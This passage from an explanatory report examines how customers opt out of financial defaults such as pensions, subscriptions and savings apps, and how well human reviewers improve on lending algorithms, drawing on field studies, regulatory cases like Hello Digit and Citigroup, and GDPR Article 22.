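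They estimate that clients with a high-retention adviser begin with as much confidence as they would have after seeing about 20 years of performance data, compared with about 12 years for clients with a low-retention adviser. If a month's return falls two percentage points short of what they expected, clients with a high-retention adviser lower their estimate of the service's yearly advantage by about 0.10 points, and those with a low-retention adviser lower theirs by about 0.17.

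High-retention advisers also provide an extra ongoing benefit equal to a return of 0.3% a year. This is about the same as the fee, so Greig and colleagues suggest that these clients may feel they are getting the service for free. The researchers estimate that having a high-retention adviser is worth 9.6% of a client's initial wealth over their whole time as an investor. Nearly all of this comes from the ongoing benefit; greater confidence alone is worth about 0.4%.

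These values are less certain than the difference in quit rates. If the estimation errors for the two types of adviser are independent, the gaps in confidence and in ongoing benefit are each only about 1.3 times their standard error. The 9.6% also depends on the assumption that clients earn about 2.5 percentage points a year more with the service than they would investing on their own. Greig and colleagues took the 2.5 points from average returns during the study. But clients held about 23% of their money in cash before joining, compared with 2% for clients in the service, so part of the advantage may come from taking more risk while markets were mostly rising.

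### Whether reassurance is a defect or a service

In their model, Greig and colleagues infer the ongoing benefit from clients staying. The estimate would rise if an adviser made clients feel either looked after or awkward about leaving. They also don't try to separate confidence based on good information from confidence based on persuasion, because both lead clients to behave the same way.

The peace of mind that comes from being able to call an adviser is still worth paying for, even if the investor's portfolio is identical to everyone else's. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, a field experiment on investment advice, also found that involving a human helped largely by making the advice more emotionally appealing. People buy many services partly for how those services make them feel, and there is no obvious reason to treat financial advice differently.

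The reassurance kept clients of this American service in diversified portfolios of mostly index funds, whose average management fee was 0.07%, and made them less likely to leave after a loss. That is probably good for most clients' finances as well as their nerves. But the same skill would work just as well to keep people in an expensive or unsuitable product. Rossi, one of the researchers, told PKU Financial Review (*The Battle for Trust in Robo-Advisory*, 2026) that many American advisers charge a percentage of the assets they manage, which gives them a reason to keep every client, including those who should leave.

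Reassurance is therefore a service when the client knows what it costs and the product would be worth keeping without it, but a defect when it replaces a necessary check. A provider could test its advisers by looking at clients whose circumstances no longer suit the product. Good advisers should lose more of these clients than poor advisers do, even if they keep more clients overall.

### What providers tell their customers

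The Chinese lenders and the French savers both reacted to what the provider told them. The lending platform reported the number of recent defaults, and lenders moved away from whichever method had just produced more defaults. The French robo-adviser told savers when their portfolio had drifted from its target, and they often moved back toward it.

An alert tied to a specific action can raise the share of problems that customers correct without prompting them to reconsider everything else. An on–off switch applies to every future decision, so a lender who turns the algorithm off after three bad loans also gives up the next hundred good ones. Customers still need the switch when the whole service is failing, as Hello Digit's did when it kept causing overdrafts. Providers should therefore keep the switch but avoid giving last month's losses the most prominent place beside it. The Chinese platform,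 for instance, could have shown the default rate over a full year next to the rate it had predicted.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the two services differed in much more than the type of control. Peer-to-peer loans are riskier than diversified funds, and the Chinese lenders could choose loans by hand every day, while the French savers could move money only among the funds their employer offered. A firm test would randomly assign customers of one service to receive either alerts or a switch. Nearly 98% of the employees who could have had the French alerts never subscribed, so for most savers the default matters more than how well an alert is written.

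## Enrolment and payment records: who opts out of a default

Most evidence on how people treat financial defaults comes from arrangements without AI, such as pension deductions from monthly pay or subscriptions that renew until the customer cancels. These arrangements resemble a robo-adviser with default execution but are far more common. More than 22 million British employees save in a workplace pension, while the French robo-adviser had 14,635 subscribers.

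These records show how many people leave a default, when they leave and what prompts them. A provider relies on the same kind of evidence when it points out that hardly any of its customers opt out. The records can't show how well people catch an algorithm's errors, because a fixed deduction makes no forecasts.

### How much a pension default decides

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account that employees pay into from their salaries. In April 1998, a large health care and insurance company began enrolling new employees in its plan automatically instead of requiring them to sign up. Unless they opted out or chose a different rate or fund, the company put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a low-risk investment similar to a savings account. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired in the year after this change with those hired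 in the year before.

When both groups had been at the company for 3 to 15 months, 86% of the automatically enrolled employees were in the plan, compared with 37% of the earlier employees. The earlier employees had been eligible for only three months at that point, but a year later their participation was only 49%.

The two groups of employees were similar, so probably 14% would stay out under either arrangement, between 37% and 49% would join under either, and the remaining 37% to 49% would accept whichever default the company set. The opt-out rate is almost no evidence of what this last group wanted. If the 86% enrolment rate showed that employees approved of the plan, the lower rate among earlier employees would show that at least half of them disapproved of it.

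The default also affected people who would have saved anyway. Of the automatically enrolled participants, 76% contributed exactly 3% of their pay, a rate that only about 10% of earlier participants had chosen. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% to 4.4%. Much, but not all, of this fall came from new savers joining at 3%. Madrian and Shea calculate that the extra savers made up 48.5% of new employees and that another 4.4% would have chosen 3% anyway. Together these groups account for about 53% of new employees, but 65% contributed at the default rate. The remaining 12% or so would probably have picked a different rate without the default, usually a higher one. Averaged over all employees, including those who saved nothing, contributions still rose from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%.

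Madrian and Shea attribute employees' tendency to keep the default partly to inertia and partly to a belief that the default is the company's advice. Customers of a robo-adviser could easily make the same assumption about a setting the firm turned on for them.

### Opt-outs in Britain

Britain began introducing automatic pension enrolment in 2012. Employers must enrol staff who earn more than £10,000 a year and are aged between 22 and the State Pension age. At least 8% of a set band of earnings goes into the pension, including at least 3% from the employer.

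Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher* reports figures that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) released in July 2026. They show that 22.6 million eligible employees were saving in 2025, and that 11–12% of new savers opted out in the latest year, up from 8–10% in DWP's *Workplace pension participation and savings trends of eligible employees* (2025). One pensions executive quoted in the article thinks pressure on household budgets may explain the rise. DWP's *Workplace pension participation and savings trends* (2026) describes opt-outs as still low.

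In DWP's *Workplace pension participation and savings trends statistics* (2025), the opt-out rate covers only people who leave during a set period after joining. A separate measure counts established savers who actively decide to stop, and in the 2025 report this was under 1% a quarter. But if 1% of the remaining savers stopped every quarter and none restarted, about 18% would have stopped after five years.

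Employees who opt out usually give up their employer's contribution and some tax relief. Many of those who stay therefore have a good reason to, whether or not they have thought about it carefully. It is less certain that customers who pay a fee to a robo-adviser have a good reason to stay.

### People who leave later

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) followed savers for longer than most earlier research. The study covered nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, between 2005 and 2011. The increases added 1% of pay each year, up to a maximum, unless the employee declined. The researchers compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

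They estimate that these policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of income when they use the methods of the early studies, but by 0.6% in their most complete estimate. Employees without the automatic policies gradually raised their own contributions, which closed much of the gap. Many employees also left their jobs before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and people who changed jobs cashed out 42% of their account balances.

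The other reason is that many employees declined the automatic increases. Across a larger sample of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the increase on the first date it was due, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. An influential early study had put acceptance at about 85%, but for most of its plans the data ended before the first increase took effect. The data for those plans therefore left out employees who waited to opt out until the increase was about to reduce their pay.

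These employees were still in the plan, so anyone judging satisfaction by the opt-out rate for enrolment would have counted them as satisfied. They had opted out of one function and kept the rest, as a Betterment customer can by turning off auto-adjust.

Acceptance was higher at plans run by Vanguard, at about 63% after one year and 60% after three. Choi and colleagues suggest that the date of each increase may have been more noticeable to employees in their sample. If so, the same policy can produce different opt-out rates depending on how aware people are that a change is coming. Their sample of nine firms is also small, but even with Vanguard's acceptance rates, the two policies together raised saving by only 1.1% of income.

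### When customers must choose again

When a bank replaces a payment card, customers usually have to enter the new card's details to keep a subscription. They then have to decide whether to continue, much as people who change jobs have to decide what to do with their savings. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses card replacements to study ten large American subscription services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. Its main sample contains 635,021 subscriptions, each on a card that the bank replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after the customer signed up.

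Before a subscriber's payment card is replaced, satisfied customers and those who have forgotten about the subscription look the same in the records, because both keep paying. After the replacement, the subscription ends unless the customer enters the new card details, which those who value the service have a reason to do. Most cards expire on a schedule unrelated to the quality of the service, so a jump in cancellations at that point probably isn't due to a fall in quality.

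The share of original subscribers who remained fell by about eight percentage points a month around the time their cards were replaced, compared with two points in other months. One service lost hardly anyone in an ordinary month, which its managers could have taken as a sign that customers loved the product, but it lost more than 30% of its subscribers when their cards changed.

Einav and colleagues doubt that the jump came from customers moving their subscriptions to a different card, because spending on groceries and petrol returned fully to its earlier level on the new cards. However, entering card details takes some effort, so a few contented customers probably let their subscriptions lapse too. About a fifth of all subscribers who stopped paying for at least two months came back within the study's 25 months. The jump therefore probably overstates how many people wanted to leave for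 good.

Einav and colleagues built two models of why people keep paying. In the first, customers cancel as soon as they notice that they no longer want the service, but they make an active decision in only 18% of months on average. This inattention raises the companies' revenue by 87%. In the second, customers are always attentive but find cancelling a nuisance, and this raises revenue by 120%. The effects vary widely. In the inattention model, the average subscription to one service would shrink from 14.2 months to 3.9 if customers were fully attentive.

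The payment data fit the inattention and nuisance models about equally well. Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more, though they call their evidence circumstantial. They cite a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. The nuisance model also requires cancellation costs that they describe as "sometimes implausibly big", another reason to doubt that hassle explains everything.

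### Why a low opt-out rate is weak evidence of consent

Suppose 10% of a service's customers would leave if asked, but only 5% of all customers check their account in a given month. If those who would leave check as often as everyone else, 0.5% of all customers leave in the first month.

The 0.5% rate is the share of customers who want to leave multiplied by the share who are paying attention, so very different services can have the same rate.

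| Would leave if asked | Check in a given month | Leave in the first month | Leave when everyone is asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |

All three providers could truthfully advertise that 99.5% of their customers stayed last month, including the one whose customers would half disappear if asked.

Waiting longer reveals more of the unhappy customers, but only slowly. In the second row, about 4.6% of the original customers would have left after a year, and another 5.4% would still be paying for something they didn't want. Total departures are more informative than the monthly rate, but still exclude more than half of the unhappy customers.

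Unhappy customers may check more often than others. If they were four times as likely to check, 2% of all customers would leave in the first month, and the rate would be a better guide. This difference seems most likely when something obvious goes wrong, such as an overdraft, and least likely when a portfolio is slightly too expensive, since nothing prompts the customer to look.

A robo-adviser could measure consent directly by asking a random sample of customers whether they want to continue, then comparing their exit rate with that of other customers. Staying and leaving should take the same number of taps, whereas replacing a payment card makes staying harder than leaving. The firm should also avoid asking during a market crash, when the answers might mostly reflect panic.

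### What Hello Digit's customers could see and stop

Hello Digit, the savings app whose transfers caused overdrafts, charged $5 a month and promised to help people save money "without thinking about it". Customers who believed this promise had no reason to check the transfers, which made the app's mistakes more serious.

The CFPB found in a 2022 order that Digit knew from the beginning that its algorithm could not precisely predict a suitable amount to take (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Enters Into Consent Order With Fintech Company*, 2022). The algorithm also sometimes relied on out-of-date or inaccurate information, according to Goodman and Tilley's *CFPB Announces $2.7 Million Fine Against Consumer Budget-Management Fintech Company* (2022). Digit agreed to the order without admitting or denying the allegations.

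Digit estimated that its service had caused overdrafts for 1–2% of its users, according to Vixio's *Hello Digit, Goodbye Savings* (2022). The company received complaints about overdrafts every day and nearly 70,000 requests for reimbursement from 2017 onwards.

Customers had some control. An undated copy of the company's help text, Comparably's *Digit FAQs*, describes a setting that made the app save only while the checking account was above a balance the customer chose. The company usually recommended at least $100. Finder reports in a later review that customers could text "pause" or "withdraw". It is unclear whether both options existed throughout the period the order covers.

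Neither option would reliably have prevented an overdraft. Suppose a customer sets the minimum at $100. The app last recorded a balance of $300, but a $280 rent payment has gone out since then, leaving $20. The app still uses the $300 figure, so it takes $60 and overdraws the account by $40. The customer could have checked their balance at any time, but had no way to know the app was using an old one. Texting "pause" would have helped only if they had seen the problem coming, and for many people the first sign was probably the bank's fee.

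The company's refund policy made things worse. NAFCU's *Algorithmic Action* (2022), a compliance article from an American credit union association that quotes the order at length, describes an internal rule that limited each customer to two reimbursements. Digit also refused claims from people who had disconnected their checking account or cancelled the service because of an overdraft. Customers who sensibly left after an overdraft therefore lost their refund, while those who stayed connected to protect their claim risked another overdraft.

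This weakened the pressure that opting out is supposed to put on a company, since an overdraft cost Digit less when the angry customer left. The CFPB ordered Digit to pay a $2.7 million penalty and at least $68,145 to customers whose claims it had refused. If a typical overdraft fee was $35, that minimum would cover fewer than 2,000 fees. Digit may have already paid most valid claims, or the final bill may have been much higher than the minimum.

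The order required refunds and a compliance plan, and barred Digit from misrepresenting its savings tool again. So it mainly addressed the gap between what Digit promised and what its algorithm did. With an honest warning about overdrafts, people could have made a better decision about signing up, but they still wouldn't have known which transfer was about to cause one.

### How much time an override allows

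Savings apps differ in how much time they give customers to stop a transfer. Zopa, a British bank, lets customers skip or adjust their next automatic transfer until the day before it is due, according to its *How do I skip, adjust or cancel auto-saves?*. That gives customers time to adjust for a bill they expect, but not for one that arrives on the morning of the transfer.

Cleo's *What if I am in my overdraft?* tells users of the budgeting app that they can cancel a transfer while it is pending. Transfers take four business days, which gives people more time to cancel but also more time to spend the money by mistake. The page promises that automatic saving will never cause an overdraft, but it also warns that spending the pending amount could lead to one, so customers could still be charged a bank fee.

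A minimum balance may also give customers less protection than its name implies. The British savings app Chip pauses transfers if the account is already below the customer's minimum, but a transfer can still take the account below that amount. Chip warns of this on its help page *What do the different autosave settings mean?* and recommends setting the minimum a little higher than necessary. This advice is easy to follow, but customers who rely on the label without reading the page will think the minimum is guaranteed.

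### Obstacles to leaving

Some people decide to leave but give up because of the steps, fees or delays involved. Einav and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fraccaroli, Mahoney and Thabet which found that many newspapers make subscriptions difficult to cancel. It is harder to measure how many people these obstacles stop, because in the card data, someone who forgot about a subscription looks the same as someone who gave up halfway through cancelling it.

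Pension savers often take their money out even when doing so is expensive. Americans under 59½ usually pay a 10% tax penalty, on top of income tax, if they take cash out of a 401(k), yet 42% of the money came out when people left their jobs. Not all of these withdrawals were by choice, because employers could close accounts holding less than $1,000 without the employee's consent. Some people may also have badly needed the money. The figure doesn't show that fees have no effect, since more people might have withdrawn their savings if there had been no penalty.

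An obstacle can benefit the customer. Choi and colleagues suggest making savings from old jobs harder to withdraw, because people who cash them out may have much less to live on in retirement. Digit's refund rule, by contrast, protected only the company. A useful test is whether customers would accept the obstacle if someone explained it when they signed up. Many people would agree to lock away a pension, but it is hard to imagine anyone agreeing to lose a refund because they cancelled a faulty service.

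Lawmakers have concentrated on making it easier to cancel. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024 that would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. An older law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, requires online sellers to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges. From June 2026, the European Union's Directive 2023/2673 requires a clearly labelled withdrawal function for contracts made online. It applies only to the short period in which consumers can withdraw from a new contract, so it doesn't help someone who wants to leave later. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides for renewal reminders and easier exits from subscriptions, but left the starting date to later regulations.

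An easy way to cancel helps people who have decided to leave but does little for those who have forgotten they are paying. Einav and colleagues estimate that making customers actively renew every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue companies earn from inattention. They assume that prices and sign-ups would stay the same, which they might not. In a field experiment they cite, fewer people signed up for a European newspaper subscription when it renewed automatically, so some customers evidently expect to forget.

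The same rule would harm pension savers. If saving stopped every six months unless employees renewed it, many of the 37% to 49% who go along with the default would probably stop saving without meaning to. A provider can ask customers to decide again without treating silence as a wish to leave. A pension could continue if the saver doesn't reply, while an app that has just caused an overdraft could stop taking money until the customer restarts it.

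## Professional reviewers: experiments and failures

Customers who dislike a savings app can leave it, but leaving doesn't help an applicant whom a lender's model has already refused a loan. The applicant may be able to ask for human review, which some laws require lenders to provide. The value of that review depends on what the reviewer adds to the model's decision, and a reviewer who confirms every refusal only makes the applicant wait longer for the same answer.

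Suppose 100 refused applicants ask for a review, and the model was wrong about 10 of them. One reviewer reverses 10 refusals at random. On average, that helps one wrongly refused applicant and gives loans to nine people the model had correctly refused. Another reviewer also reverses 10 refusals, but six of those applicants had been wrongly refused. Both reviewers have a reversal rate of 10%, so a lender that published this figure would tell applicants very little about whether a review is worth requesting.

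### What a reviewer needs

A useful reviewer needs time to examine the case, information the model lacks, authority to change the decision, and no penalty for disagreeing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a similar list by Sterz and colleagues, in which overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when they should, control over their own actions (which fatigue can weaken), and the motivation to do the job properly.

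Time is the easiest of these to cut. In their own workshops, Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Ben Green, who studies human oversight at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to get through (quoted in Ford School, 2025).

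Extra information matters because a reviewer who sees only what the model saw can only score the same data again, more slowly. A reviewer who phones the applicant might learn that three missed payments all fell during a hospital stay.

Giving loan officers the authority to overrule a model is not enough if using it is risky for them. When an officer approves a loan against the model's advice and the borrower defaults, everyone can see whose decision it was. But when the officer confirms a mistaken refusal, the applicant goes elsewhere and the lender never learns of the mistake. An officer who wants to avoid blame will therefore agree with most refusals, even if no rule requires it.

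### Lenders who could adjust the score

In the best-known experiment in favour of human discretion, *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when it becomes easier to disagree with a model's recommendations. They studied 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. These companies used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit. The average company had more than 7,000 customers, so its staff could not investigate them all.

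From 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the companies also had a slider on the screen. It started at the recommended limit, and the instructions invited staff to move it up or down if they had private information about the customer. Staff at the other companies saw only the recommendation.

The slider mattered because many employers restricted when staff could depart from the model. Some never allowed it, and others required a senior manager's approval. Staff often had to include the platform's credit report when documenting a loan. Moving the slider changed the limit in that report, so staff could use their judgement and still have the right paperwork.

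Companies with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the control group did. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, but didn't lend more overall. Over the next two months, the share of their lending that became overdue fell by 13% more than in the control group.

The improvement came from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model probably had the least information. For publicly listed firms and private firms that used social media, the slider made no clear difference to payments. Costello and colleagues did not register these comparisons in advance, but based them on earlier research on relationship lending. The pattern is consistent with staff adding private knowledge.

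Staff also used their discretion for other purposes. Among customers with many competing suppliers, payment performance worsened when staff had the slider. Orders also rose by 68% more at companies with the slider than in the control group, so these companies may have accepted slower payers to win sales. The abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), also reports stronger effects in competitive markets.

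The experiment compares more discretion with less, but doesn't test the model alone. Even without the slider, some companies departed from the recommendations, and across the whole study actual lending differed from the recommended amounts by 62% on average. The follow-up was short, and Costello served on the platform's advisory board. These reviewers dealt with their borrowers regularly and worked for the company that would lose money if they were wrong. A bank employee who reviews a stranger's refused application has neither advantage to the same degree.

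### Reviewers who know no more than the model

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a study of 1,411 people working in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. These professionals had full authority but no extra information. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre led the study.

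The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes to simulate a job, and played a game that simulated repaying a loan. In the game, each applicant received 100 units (worth €4.30), which grew to 300, and then chose how much to return to the lender. On average, they returned 108 units.

The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" models left those two out. Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either unaided or with one of the models, and earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those using a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

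The professionals followed the fair models no more readily than the generic ones. Even when a model's overall grades for two applicants were two points apart, the professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, but on average they earned no more than colleagues who had no AI.

The professionals ignored the models often enough to lose the benefit of their accuracy, but still absorbed some of their bias. Professionals working unaided tended to favour women and Germans. Fair models removed the preference for women, while generic models turned it into a preference for men. The generic models also led the professionals to discriminate against Italians, and the fair ones did not remove bias by nationality.

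In a summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That is a fair conclusion about the reviewers in this experiment, but it may not hold for reviewers who can find out more about applicants. The researchers deliberately limited the models to the characteristics that the professionals could also see, so the professionals could add only their own opinions. The "loan" also measured generosity more than ability to repay, which made a banker's experience much less useful. The researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants, so following them might pay less in practice.

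Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who thought their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation. The experiment gave them no chance to do this. They asked for guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer first, so a refused applicant may not find a human more sympathetic than an automated system.

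### Loan officers with the final say

At a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, loan officers made the lending decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back alongside the AI, partly because regulators had capped interest rates and the AI could no longer set risky borrowers' rates high enough to cover the risk. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the loans the company approved in 2024.

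The company gives its reviewers much of what they need. The AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly chosen officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer makes the final decision and must record the reasons.

Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms. On average, officers increased profit, mainly by changing the amount lent. Their contribution varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the money lent. The table shows the researchers' estimates of what influenced the officers' contribution, converted into renminbi.

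| Circumstance | Change in officer's contribution per 100,000 renminbi lent |
| --- | --- |
| Officer used information that is hard to put into a database | +210 to +450 |
| Personal ties, weak monitoring or pressure to approve more loans | −580 to −970 |
| Signs of algorithm aversion or fatigue | −230 to −1,430 |

The useful information included whether a borrower's family would help and the reason for a lawsuit. Officers added less value when a borrower came from their home town, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and when they worked at peak hours or around a national holiday. These are correlations, and people who apply just before a holiday may differ from other applicants. But the estimates suggest that a tired or conflicted officer can easily lose more value than a well-informed one adds.

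In July 2024, the company began explicitly counting loan quality when it evaluated officers. Afterwards, the officers' extra information added more value and conflicts of interest did less harm, but algorithm aversion and fatigue did more harm. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have made those two problems worse. Holding reviewers responsible for results gives them a reason to be careful, but it may also make them more reluctant to trust a sound recommendation.

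The study covers only approved loans, so its measure doesn't count the profit lost when an officer rejects a good applicant. Profit also measures success only for the lender. An officer can raise it by charging a higher interest rate, which doesn't benefit the borrower.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but humans did much worse on risky and complex ones. This casts doubt on the common practice of automating easy applications and sending hard ones to a person. People are worse than software at combining many known facts, so a hard case is worth sending to a person only if they can learn something new about it.

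### Knowing when to disagree

Reviewers also need some sign of which decisions deserve their attention. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan evaluation in which some evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that showing these factors did not substantially increase the number of disagreements but made them more selective and effective.

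Evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations that seemed internally inconsistent, such as a refusal when most of the factors the algorithm highlighted counted in the applicant's favour. According to Lu, these overrides reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from relatively few cases, and decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with it too often.

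The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw explanations too, but these didn't help, probably in part because the professionals had nothing to check them against. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?*, another field experiment, at an Asian microloan company, found that evaluators' decisions improved significantly when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. An explanation shows what the model considered, which is most useful to a reviewer who knows of information the model didn't use.

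Some lenders might prefer the model to flag its uncertain predictions for a person to decide. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that this can harm applicants from disadvantaged groups. If the model tentatively rates an applicant as low risk, a prejudiced lender can override it and refuse the loan. Human review at the applicant's request avoids this danger because the applicant has already been refused, so the reviewer cannot make the outcome worse. But it helps only those who ask, and people who are used to refusals may be the least likely to ask.

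### When human approval mainly reassures

Human involvement can make advice more persuasive without making it better. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* studies a large German savings bank that gave its bankers the final say over AI-generated investment advice. The bankers changed the type of advice significantly, but its average quality stayed about the same. Customers nevertheless followed it more closely than advice from the AI alone, especially on riskier investments.

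Customers followed the advice about as closely when the researchers labelled it as coming from a human alone, so following it apparently didn't depend on believing that a banker and an AI make better decisions together. The reassurance left customers better off because the advice was good.

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress officials' discretion, and some demand that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms.

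Automation bias, which is part of Green's case, can get worse as the technology improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. Recruiters with a better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with a worse one.

The lending studies suggest a different weakness, in that the Joint Research Centre's professionals and some of the Chinese loan officers relied too little on good recommendations. Loan officers probably have an opinion about each applicant and see judging applicants as their own expertise. Automation bias seems more likely among people who approve routine payments, because nearly all the payments are correct and these people have no opinion about each one and little reason to form one.

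The newer evidence also suggests that Green's conclusion is too sweeping for lending, where reviewers have sometimes improved on a good model. Results from the courts are similarly mixed. *Man and machine (2026)*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes frequent overrides and a study in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm. Whether review works depends on who does it and under what conditions. This supports Green's proposal that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency must show evidence that its planned form of oversight works and then submit that evidence for public review and approval. A bank could also require itself to produce such evidence before adopting an algorithm.

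### Approvals that failed

Regulators and courts have described several cases in which people overseeing a computer system failed to prevent a very large loss. These cases involve trading and payments, and the original mistake was often human, but the people overseeing the systems needed the same things as a loan reviewer.

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business meant to sell $58 million of shares. An input error created an order worth $444 billion, according to the 2024 final notice from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling through the rest. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

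The trader had the authority to stop the order but lacked usable information. Reading 711 warnings at two seconds each would take nearly 24 minutes, and a single message reading "You are about to sell $444 billion of shares" would have made that unnecessary. The trader was also checking their own work, and someone who believes they typed the right number will tend to dismiss warnings. No sensible person would want to place such an order, so a control that blocked all of it would have been enough, without anyone's judgement.

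Adding more reviewers doesn't help if they all misunderstand the same thing. In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and intended to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It sent them nearly $900 million of its own money as well. According to the federal district court's 2021 opinion, one person entered the payment, a second checked it and a third gave final approval. They had to change three settings in the software to keep the principal inside the bank, but all three people thought changing one was enough.

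If each of three independent reviewers misses 10% of errors, only one error in 1,000 gets past them all. But if the reviewers share a false belief about the software, the second and third add almost nothing. Citibank's reviewers again lacked the information they needed. A warning showed that money would leave the bank but not how much, and they were expecting an interest payment to go out anyway. Some lenders refused to return the money, and Citibank won the right to recover it only on appeal in 2022.

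Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had people watching its systems but no good way for them to respond. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program began sending large numbers of unintended orders to the stock market. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, it made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The firm was losing roughly $10 million a minute, so staff had very little time to diagnose the fault.

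They also lacked information that the firm already had. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails referring to the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The firm had no adequate written procedure for such an incident. While trying to fix the problem, staff made the losses worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working properly. A rule that automatically stopped trading once losses or positions passed a limit would not have required anyone to understand the fault first.

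In February 2025, people at the crypto exchange Bybit approved a fraudulent transfer because they could not see what they were really approving. The FBI put the theft at about $1.5 billion.

Failures like these are over-represented in the public record. A bank that loses hundreds of millions of dollars may end up in court, but banks rarely disclose the mistaken payments that their employees stop. These cases are therefore useful for understanding how approvals can fail, but not for estimating how often they do.

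A firm can test its own reviewers by adding known errors to their queues, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. It should mix the errors with sound decisions and count the reviewers' mistakes on both, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. A lender that ran this test could tell refused applicants how often its reviewers catch errors, which is more useful than a promise that a human will look at their case.

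## Legal rights to refuse automation or ask for human review

In several places, the law requires lenders to offer refused applicants a human review. Several laws also seem to let applicants opt out of automated decisions, but their exceptions are so broad that most borrowers will only get a review.

### Europe's ban and its exceptions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to avoid decisions made "solely" by automated means if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679, Article 22*, 2016). The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, explains that Article 22 is a prohibition, so lenders must comply even if applicants don't invoke the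 right.

*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions that allow a lender to decide by software alone: the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. When a lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

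European data protection authorities have advised that automation isn't "necessary" if a less intrusive method would work as well. A lender with 30,000 applications a week would have a better case than one with 30, which would struggle to meet that standard because its staff could read them all.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing this test as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The Commission also reworded the article to describe when automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would replace a prohibition with a permission.

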